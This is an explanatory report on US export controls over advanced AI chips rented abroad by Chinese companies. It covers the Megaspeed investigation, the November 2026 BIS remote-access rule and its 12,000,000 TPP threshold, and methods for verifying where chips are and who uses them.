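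But the customer's money appears to have helped pay for the chips, and the customer held a claim on the company that owned them. The Financial Times, as cited by AsiaOne, reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business to Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about US$2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. If Megaspeed had failed to deliver, Apex might have tried to take over Speedmatrix and its controlled chips. Even if the contract is lawful, a rental financed this way is closer to ownership than an ordinary cloud account is.

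US officials suspect that chips went to users who were not allowed to have them. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a government timeline quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The next month American agents, working with Singapore's authorities, made an on-site check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

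The public learned of the inquiry in October 2025, when The New York Times reported on it. The newspaper drew on more than six current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). Days later, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary that Megaspeed was a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government and had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips (Cotton, 2025).

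If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, any sale of advanced chips to it after 17 November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. But Cotton's letter is an allegation, and Megaspeed's registered owner is Swiftdata, in Singapore.

The Justice Department has since taken over the case as a criminal investigation. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the two departments confirmed this in November 2026. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. Officials will presume that applications for licences to supply them should be refused. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had happened, and a criminal conviction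 would require much stronger proof.

Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent imported AI hardware on to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (2026). In a separate case, Singapore has charged an executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, so those servers should not count toward Megaspeed's total.

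Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and by late November 2026 no authority had found that it broke the rules. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

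Counting the chips in Megaspeed's data centres could settle part of the dispute. If all the chips it imported are there, little reason would remain to suspect smuggling, though it would still be unclear who controlled the company and what its customers did. If many are missing, the rental business may have been a cover for some of the purchases. Either result would come late. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a year after the imports began, and the blacklisting came seventeen months after that.

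### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it said in its *News and Updates* (2026) that technical progress had made it "increasingly possible" to use American computing power remotely, including through data centres in third countries. It gave no figure for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Statistics on who owns chips don't show how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad. A cluster in Malaysia used only by Alibaba does not appear under Alibaba's name in Epoch AI's figures. Comparing American-owned and Chinese-owned chips will therefore understate what Chinese developers can use by the amount they rent abroad. Smuggling also makes the number of chips inside China uncertain.

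A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. That is almost nine times the June 2024 deposit, but nobody has published how much of the total went to Megaspeed.

The number of chips such a sum would rent is hard to estimate without seeing the contracts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, $4.2 billion would rent about 240,000 chips for one year, or 48,000 for five. If the prepayment covered only part of the rent, the true number would be higher. Newer chips cost more per hour and do more work, so computing power can't be estimated from the number of chips alone.

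Speedmatrix, one provider, reported US$2.2 billion in assets in its accounts for the end of 2024. If all of that had been H100 servers, at an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of the machine, the company would have owned about 55,000 chips. The real number was probably lower, since its assets may also have included cash, deposits and other equipment. Even 55,000 would be less than 2% of the 2.9 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI and Anthropic were using a year later.

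One company's accounts are not enough to reliably estimate how much all Chinese developers rent. A reliable total would have to come from the providers' billing records. Before November 2026, US export rules imposed no general duty on foreign data centres to send those records to the US government.

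## How governments count and check the chips a provider uses

BIS measures computing power by adding up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), the same figure it already used to decide which chips need an export licence. A rule that let each customer rent up to 1,000 chips would allow more computing power whenever a provider upgraded its machines, because one new chip can do the work of several older ones. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can fall under US controls if it packs that performance into a small enough area.

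### From one chip to the threshold

BIS defined the measure in its October 2023 chip rule. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The legal formula for a chip's processing performance is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

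Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the faster version of the H100. That speed depends on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed and each operation counts double.

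The November 2026 rule covers data centres that give companies headquartered in China, or in the other places it names, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross the threshold. They would fill 95 standard servers and draw roughly a megawatt.

One rack of the newest hardware may be enough to cross the threshold, and two certainly are. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) identifies Nvidia's latest rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 chips. Nvidia has advertised each chip at about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. This gives the rack a TPP of about 10 million at the lower speed and 14.4 million at the higher one.

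The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. The difference matters if, for example, two Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, because together they exceed the threshold but neither does alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up the chips. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

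### How high the threshold is

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule contained several limits in the same unit. They appear in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold for serving certain customers | 12,000,000 | 758 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: yearly allowance per recipient | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: total for a country under a quota, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
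| AI Diffusion Rule: one approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |

The yearly allowance, more than twice the November threshold, would have let a company outside the arms-embargoed group buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The November threshold instead limits how much capacity a data centre can offer to Chinese and certain other customers, regardless of who owns the chips or when they arrived.

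To use the allowance, a buyer had to certify that the order would not put the buyer over the yearly limit, counting deliveries from all sellers, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. The seller also had to tell BIS about shipments totalling more than 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. Without the certificates, a buyer could have used its full allowance with one seller and then started again with another.

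BIS based the largest limit in the table on its forecast of the clusters that developers would need for the most advanced models. It aimed to keep approved companies about 12 months behind the leaders. By that forecast, even a cluster a year behind would have about 356 times the November threshold by the end of 2026.

The threshold is far below the computing power a customer would need to train a leading model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 order. BIS justifies the rule by the danger of "training or running" advanced models. Running them is the stronger reason for such a low threshold, because a few racks can serve a finished model to many users. A low threshold also makes it harder for a customer to avoid the rule by combining several small rentals.

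### Why linked data centres count together

If governments counted each building separately, a provider could stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites. A customer with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore would have nearly 16 million TPP in total, but each site would have just under 8 million.

The November rule prevents this by adding up the chips in "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Distance does not matter, because the connection can be digital.

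Developers already have technical reasons to spread one cluster over several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the largest clusters now need more power and cooling than a single data centre can provide. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect clusters across regions. Each building in such a cluster would cross the November threshold on its own, so adding the sites together matters mainly for smaller clusters that a provider could fit into one building but chooses to divide.

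The definition may also cover ordinary cloud networks. Providers routinely copy data between sites and move work to wherever machines are free, so much of a large provider's network could count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

A customer can still spread its work over unrelated companies. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three providers, it would have 2,100 chips without any provider crossing the threshold. Counting linked sites together would catch this only if the three providers ran their data centres as one system.

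### What TPP leaves out

Two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) can differ considerably in usefulness, partly because of their memory. Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same processor, and *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, treats them as equal in processing performance. But the H200 has six stacks of fast memory to the H100's five, and its stacks are more advanced, so IFP says it runs finished models better. A provider could replace 700 H100s with 700 H200s and improve its customer's service without getting closer to the threshold.

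BIS can measure memory separately, as it did in its January 2026 policy on sales to China. That policy required chips to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. Under a TPP limit alone, Nvidia or its rivals could have added much faster memory and still qualified.

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it was powerful and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections, which remained useful for training, and BIS dropped the connection-speed test a year later. As a result, 758 chips in one tightly connected cluster have the same TPP as 758 in separate machines, although only the cluster is well suited to training a large model.

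Multiplying by bit length is also a problem because two 4-bit operations count the same as one 8-bit operation. If developers learn to do the same job with 4-bit numbers, a chip built for 4-bit arithmetic can do up to twice as much useful work with no change in its TPP. IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce the US lead in computing power to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

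TPP also measures speed, so it doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend has access to the same TPP as one that rents them for five years. To measure the size of a training run, regulators need to multiply speed by hours, the approach used for the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

TPP also does not distinguish between training and running a model. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, had only about 15% of the H100's TPP but plenty of fast memory. The low TPP left it mostly outside the controls for a time, and the memory made it good at running models. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that this mattered because chips for running models also help to build them. Developers now run models to produce training data and to let a new model practise tasks and learn from the results.

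TPP is therefore a rough measure, but a regulator can calculate it from a data sheet and a list of machines without knowing what anyone is computing. A measure that also covered memory, connections and workload would be more accurate, but it would require information that providers do not always have and that customers have reason to hide.

### What providers have had to report

The broadest US reporting duty, created by President Biden's October 2023 executive order, lasted little more than a year. It required companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, including its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. It applied only to machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them.

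In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, which removed the basis for the reports. Even if the reporting duty had survived, it would have revealed little about the rentals that the November 2026 rule covers. Its threshold was more than 60 times higher than the one in that rule, and a company could have stayed below it by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

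A narrower duty applies to validated end users, the data-centre owners that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this status to data centres to make deliveries quicker and more reliable. In return, these owners must keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, as Avellar and Grunewald describe.

Most other owners of controlled chips abroad do not have to keep such logs. BIS can look up licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a company has received, not how many it still has. If a data centre received 10,000 chips, scrapped 300 and sold 2,000, the export records would still show 10,000. An inspector who found 7,700 would have to work out what had happened to the other 2,300.

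BIS also collects information when a company applies for a licence. The rules reproduced by CustomsMobile require applicants for AI hardware to state the total TPP of each item, which is the sum of the TPP of every chip inside it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required more detail for some less powerful chips that exporters could send to China after notifying BIS: the chips' memory bandwidth, the TPP of the finished cluster, and whether outsiders would use it through a cloud service. These details cover several things that TPP leaves out, but they describe only the plan at the time of sale, and a company could build a cluster for its own use and rent it out a year later.

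### Checking the customer

Know-your-customer checks begin with the buyer's identity. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller collect the customer's legal name, registration number and address, and the names of its directors and main shareholders. The seller would then compare these with US government lists, including the Entity List, the sanctions lists and the list of military end users. Exporters already do some of this, but Avellar and Grunewald say they mostly collect documents to check that the buyer is not a front for a restricted company.

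A customer can pass an identity check without revealing who is behind it. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, rented chips in Norway from the British provider Nscale. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for a US share listing did not mention ByteDance directly. Even if each B200 counted only as much as an H100, 2,000 of them would be more than two and a half times the November threshold.

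The provider therefore has to trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent. The BIS rule of November 2026 requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the arms-embargoed group or Macau. This search is wider than the headquarters test requires. A Chinese investor's minority stake might not make a customer Chinese under that test, but the provider still has to investigate it.

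Several companies sell software that searches business registers and company filings for such connections. The software can miss a connection if its data is incomplete or out of date, for example when a company has recently changed owner or a register is closed to the public. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually have to approve the services that companies can rely on.

The customer then declares what it wants the computing power for, and the provider checks whether this fits the customer's ordinary business. A small biology laboratory that asks for an unusually large cluster should attract questions. But an online retailer that really needs thousands of chips could use some of them for something else, and a determined buyer could purchase such a retailer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate this check as low in effectiveness.

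### Warning signs and the cloud proposal

Sellers must also watch for warning signs throughout the deal. Examples in BIS's general guidance include orders that do not fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment unsuited to its stated destination. A seller who sees such a sign must ask more questions. A company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from explaining their plans is "self-blinding" and cannot use its ignorance as a defence.

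In guidance on advanced chips issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to check when a customer was founded, because a company formed after the October 2022 controls might exist to evade them. It also told them to ask who owned the customer and whether the receiving data centre had the power, cooling and space to run the machines. The power check is useful because an electricity supply is harder to fake than a business plan. The founding date is less reliable. Megaspeed, the Singapore provider now under US criminal investigation, was founded in 2015, before the controls.

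At the same time, BIS published a policy statement saying that American people and companies may need a licence to provide services if they know they are helping to train an AI model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. The statement could cover a cloud provider that sold no chips. But this depended on what the provider knew about the customer's purpose, and most providers cannot see their customers' code.

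In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a general duty for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to verify the information. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same, certify each year that they had a working system for these checks, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

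The department had not issued a final rule by the time Biden left office. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order against cyberattacks, which Trump himself had signed in January 2021. The proposal covered American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to an independent Malaysian data centre. The November 2026 rule does affect such data centres, because it requires a licence to send any quantity of advanced chips to Malaysia unless they are for a company headquartered in the United States. The rule's separate control on remote access applies only above the TPP threshold.

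Someone also has to verify that companies have done their checks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that approved auditors review each seller's files and that sellers upload a standard report on every large customer. BIS could then automatically compare these reports with licences and shipping records to find customers who had received many chips but had no report. This would reduce the temptation for sellers to omit a problematic customer.

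### Ten ways to verify a declaration

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods they believe could be working within about a year. They rate a method high if even a well-funded company with state support would find it hard to evade, and low if a moderately well-funded company could defeat it alone. The ratings are their own judgements, which they have not tested.

| What it checks | Method | Effectiveness | Already in use? |
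|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Tracing export documents | Low | In similar forms |
| Where the chips are | On-site inspections | High | Yes |
| Where the chips are | Inspections by fixed camera | Medium | In similar forms |
| Where the chips are | Video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | In similar forms |
| Where the chips are | Random requests to send chips back | High | No |
| Where the chips are | Measuring signal delay | High | No |
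| Who uses them | Stricter know-your-customer checks | Medium | Yes |
| Who uses them | Audits of those checks | Medium | In similar forms |
| What they are for | Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | In similar forms |
| What they are for | Audits of capacity supplied to customers | Medium | No |

Six of the ten methods check only where chips are. They help against smuggling, but a chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing rents over the internet would pass all six. To enforce a limit on rentals, a government needs the methods for checking customers, and none of those has a high rating.

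Inspectors have been deceived, so Avellar and Grunewald want them to confirm that the machines work and check the labels for tampering. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

Even an honest inspection covers only the place an inspector visits. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied at first on inspecting declared sites. The agency later began combining inspections with other information about a country. For chips, governments could compare a data centre's inventory with its purchases, electricity use and customers' bills.

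In a request to return chips, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a data centre's chips had gone missing, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. The owner would lose little working time, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American research centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. But BIS has no central register of serial numbers to pick from, and embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognise a copied serial number.

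### Locating a chip by signal delay

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply two milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most about 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres of the server. A reply through fibre from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 26 milliseconds.

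The server also has to verify which chip sent the reply. Each advanced chip contains a unique secret key and uses it to sign its reply. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply quickly, but that computer would not have the key.

The method gives a maximum distance rather than an exact position. A fast answer is much better evidence than a slow one, which can come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. A slow answer therefore justifies only further questions. Sending messages from several servers, which Avellar and Grunewald call landmark servers, can narrow down the area.

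Owners can still hide where a chip is by sending its traffic by a roundabout route, which makes the chip seem farther away. Making it seem closer is harder, but possible if the system allows for normal internet delays. If a server in Singapore accepted any answer within 30 milliseconds as proof that a chip was in Malaysia, a chip in Shenzhen with an unusually direct line could pass. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also alter the measurements.

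As remedies, Avellar and Grunewald propose placing many landmark servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of where each chip should be. Their high rating for this method seems to depend on both, and neither is in place. The cost would be small for a chip maker, at less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. But customers can choose whether to use Nvidia's software, and a smuggler would have no reason to turn it on. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

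A chip must be running and online to reply, so this method can't check chips during shipping and storage, when smugglers can most easily move them. One surviving part of the AI Diffusion Rule may help a little. Companies that use the rule's licence exception for making or storing chips abroad must keep a count of the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months.

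### Auditing the capacity supplied to customers

To audit the capacity it supplies, a provider collects the logs showing which machines it assigned to each customer and the bills for the same period. It uses these records to estimate how many operations each customer's jobs performed, then compares the total with the chip-hours billed. It sends the result to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year.

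Comparing the machine logs with customers' bills is the most useful safeguard. To hide a large customer, a provider would have to change both the logs and the accounts so that they matched, and the customer's payments would still appear in a bank's records.

Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits before the November rule, for a limit on the total operations a customer performed over a period. The November threshold instead limits the capacity available to a customer, so a customer can be within one limit and over the other. A customer that uses 1,500 H100s for one month and none for the next five uses as many chip-hours as one that uses 250 for six months, but the first has access to almost 24 million TPP and the second to about 4 million.

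An audit for the November rule therefore has to find the highest capacity that Chinese and other covered customers could use at any one time. This is simpler in one way, since the auditor doesn't have to estimate how hard the chips worked. But the rental dates matter, because a half-yearly total would miss a short, large rental unless the provider also reported the peak.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system for catching customers who split their work between providers. The providers would share information, as American banks do when they look for fraud. Three providers might then discover that companies with the same owner had rented 700 chips from each of them. However, competing providers would have to tell one another something about their customers, and a foreign provider could refuse to join.

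Some dangerous uses also need too little computing power for these checks to detect. Avellar and Grunewald note that work on weapons of mass destruction may not require an exceptional number of chips, and a government could get enough at home or through smuggling. Lowering the audit threshold to catch such work would also cover a great many ordinary customers.

### The agency that has to do it

BIS is small for the number of companies it oversees. In the 2024 fiscal year, it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 employees to handle every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. About a dozen of its export control officers worked abroad.

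The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year. Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026 averaged about that much every nine hours. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not close the gap, in part because the agency's technology is out of date.

They therefore want companies and independent auditors to do most of the routine work, while BIS reserves its on-site inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious cases. The auditors would need BIS's approval, since a provider might otherwise hire the least thorough one, but BIS has no system for approving auditors.

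## The US licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies

BIS took on much more of this work on 19 November 2026, when its interim final rule on remote access came into force. Interim final rules bind companies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country in the arms-embargoed group. A provider in Norway or Japan that has never dealt with BIS may therefore need BIS's permission to accept a customer.

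### Why BIS extended the chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule on the grounds that anyone with enough computing power can train and run advanced models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples include better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, attacks on computer networks, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". The bureau's case does not depend on proof that a particular Chinese tenant has done any of these things.

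The rule rarely mentions artificial intelligence because US documents now use the term "super intelligence", or SI, under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same chip that earlier rules called an advanced AI chip, and the term does not imply that anyone has built a machine more intelligent than people.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The headquarters test already restricted sales to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, but those companies could still rent the same chips. If the older control was meant to keep a Chinese company from using the chips, it makes sense to restrict renting too.

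Legally, this is a bigger step than the phrase suggests, because BIS used to regulate who received the hardware and now also regulates whom the recipient may serve. The business that now needs the licence may have no Chinese owner, and its customer never takes possession of a chip.

The law firm Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", which suggests that people expected it well before it appeared.

### What section 744.24 covers

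The control is in a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. It covers advanced chips and the computers and circuit boards that contain them, classified under 3A090 and 4A090. It also covers products that BIS lists mainly under other headings, such as encryption equipment with an advanced chip inside, and the related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other export rules restrict that memory when a company sells it separately.

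An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge", at the time of the deal, that the chips will go into a restricted data centre. As in BIS's older rules, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, so a server maker cannot protect itself by not asking who the tenants will be. If the data centre's operator lies convincingly about its customers, the server maker may have a defence, but the operator will not, because it knows who they are.

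On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require smaller AI clouds outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia's tracking software had been optional until then. Tracking should help Nvidia learn whether chips have disappeared from a data centre, but the company would probably still need the operator's customer records to learn who is renting them.

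The headquarters test applies to the customer company, wherever its users are. If a Chinese carmaker's engineers in Munich rent 5,000 chips in Norway, they trigger this section of the rule. A German carmaker's engineers could rent the same chips from Shanghai without triggering it.

To reach intermediaries, BIS also covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" such a company. If a Singapore reseller rents 1,000 chips from a data centre and passes the access on to a company in Beijing, the data centre is still serving the Beijing company.

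The rule is harder to apply to hosted models. A Chinese developer that rents machines abroad to answer its users' questions is plainly using the computing power. A Chinese retailer that sends questions to an American company's model gets only the answers, although chips still run on its behalf. A broad reading of "indirect" and "for" could include the retailer if it used the model heavily enough. Few customers would reach the threshold this way, but a provider would need to know whether to count them.

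The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. It applies the same standard to sales of certain weaker chips to China itself. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve the rental of the most advanced US AI chips, so the rule is less strict than some of its supporters imply. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule with the words "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

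### Why foreign-made machines are not exempt

US export rules usually don't apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. For most destinations the limit is 25%. Without a special provision, a manufacturer in Korea could build American chips into a machine expensive enough to keep their share of its value below the limit, then sell it to a data centre with Chinese tenants.

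Section 744.24 has no such minimum. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision because the chip stays controlled after somebody builds it into a foreign machine. A company that passes the machine on cannot use the usual allowance if anyone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but US export controls apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule had extended the version for advanced chips to every destination in the world. BIS has now formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide reach, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development in its own right. Without this reach, a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Europe might never come under the new section.

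The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted the export of some model weights, but BIS's November rule deletes the classification number for them. American policy on rented chips therefore has no separate control on the weights that a customer takes out of the data centre. It depends on stopping customers from training models or running finished ones there.

### The cloud service is still not an export

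Section 744.24 applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export. The rental matters because it is how the chip will be used, and export law has long treated dangerous uses this way. Since October 2022, for example, companies have needed a licence for a range of goods that they know will go into a supercomputer in China.

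*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's 2009 opinion that computing capacity was not subject to export rules, but does not entirely overturn it. A provider can still rent ordinary processors, or a cluster of advanced chips below the threshold, to a Chinese company without a licence under this section.

Section 744.24 seems not to cover data centres in the United States. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, and the regulations count a transfer within a country only if that country is foreign. BIS also refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres. A Chinese company therefore seems able to rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without its provider needing a licence under this section, while a provider renting it 1,000 in Norway would need one. Officials may care less about Virginia because American courts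 and investigators can reach the provider directly. But if the danger is that the company will train a military model, training it in the United States is no safer.

### How the rule applies to three data centres

Suppose a Norwegian provider orders 2,000 H100s for a new data centre and has already agreed to rent half of them to a company in Beijing. Those 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. If the seller knows about the agreement, it must get a licence before shipping. If the Beijing company had wanted only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, this rule would not have required a licence.

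The licence requirement may cover the other 1,000 chips too. BIS refers to items destined for a *data centre* that will provide the computing power, not just the machines that the Chinese company will use. On that wording, the Norwegian provider would need a licence even for chips it had reserved for a local university. It could try to avoid this by putting the Chinese customer's machines in a separate facility with no shared network, which is probably why Morrison Foerster raises the option of separation.

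Suppose a Japanese operator bought 3,000 H100s in 2025 for customers in Japan. In 2027 one customer leaves, and a company in Beijing offers to rent 1,000 of the idle chips. BIS can treat the new rental as an in-country transfer even though no machine is moved or sold, because US law defines such a transfer as a change in either an item's end use or its end user within the same foreign country. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must have a licence first, even if the operator bought the machines second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

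An existing contract can also come to need a licence. A Chinese customer with 700 H100s would cross the threshold by adding another 100. If a Chinese group bought a Japanese company that already rented 2,000 chips, the customer would then have a Chinese ultimate parent, and the operator would probably need a licence even though it had done nothing. It would therefore be sensible for every large contract to require the customer to report changes of ownership.

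The position is different for a Malaysian data centre that was already renting 3,000 H100s to a Beijing company when the rule appeared and still rents them to the same company for the same use. BIS gives such data centres until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the rental.

The operator has only 90 days to obtain the licence, and BIS's regulations allow the agency up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. An operator that spent December tracing its customers' owners could apply in January and still have no answer in February. It could reduce the rental to below the threshold while it waited, but a customer in the middle of training a model would probably object.

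The penalty for missing the deadline is also unusual, because BIS threatens to restrict the data centre's future supply of chips rather than fine it for continuing to serve the customer. This is serious for an operator that plans to expand, especially in Malaysia, because most new shipments of advanced chips to the country now need a licence anyway. An operator that already has all the machines it wants for the next five years has less to lose. Companies with chips already on the way when the rule took effect got a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

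BIS has also warned the countries that host the data centres. The Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It can also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. A host government that ignores evasion by local data centres could therefore make chips harder to get for every provider in the country.

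### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next. BIS exempts them on the grounds that such functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as training or running advanced models.

The exemption matters a great deal to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. ByteDance's TikTok and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on recommender systems, and both companies also develop advanced AI models. Without the exemption, a data centre would need a licence to help TikTok choose videos for users in Europe, which would disrupt an ordinary business but do little to slow a weapons programme. BIS sets out the exemption directly after the 90-day duty, which suggests that data centres can use it for existing Chinese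 customers as well as new ones.

The stated reason is weaker for social media than for shops. BIS includes "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule, and a social media recommender determines which claims millions of people see. A government trying to spread disinformation might find a popular recommender at least as useful as a model that writes false articles. BIS may have meant only that running a recommender does not produce a new military capability, which is easier to defend.

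The larger difficulty is checking what customers use the chips for. Chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and providers generally cannot see a customer's code or data. A customer could truthfully describe a cluster as its recommendation system, then train something else on it at night, when fewer people are shopping. Patterns in power use and network traffic might not reveal this, since companies train recommenders too.

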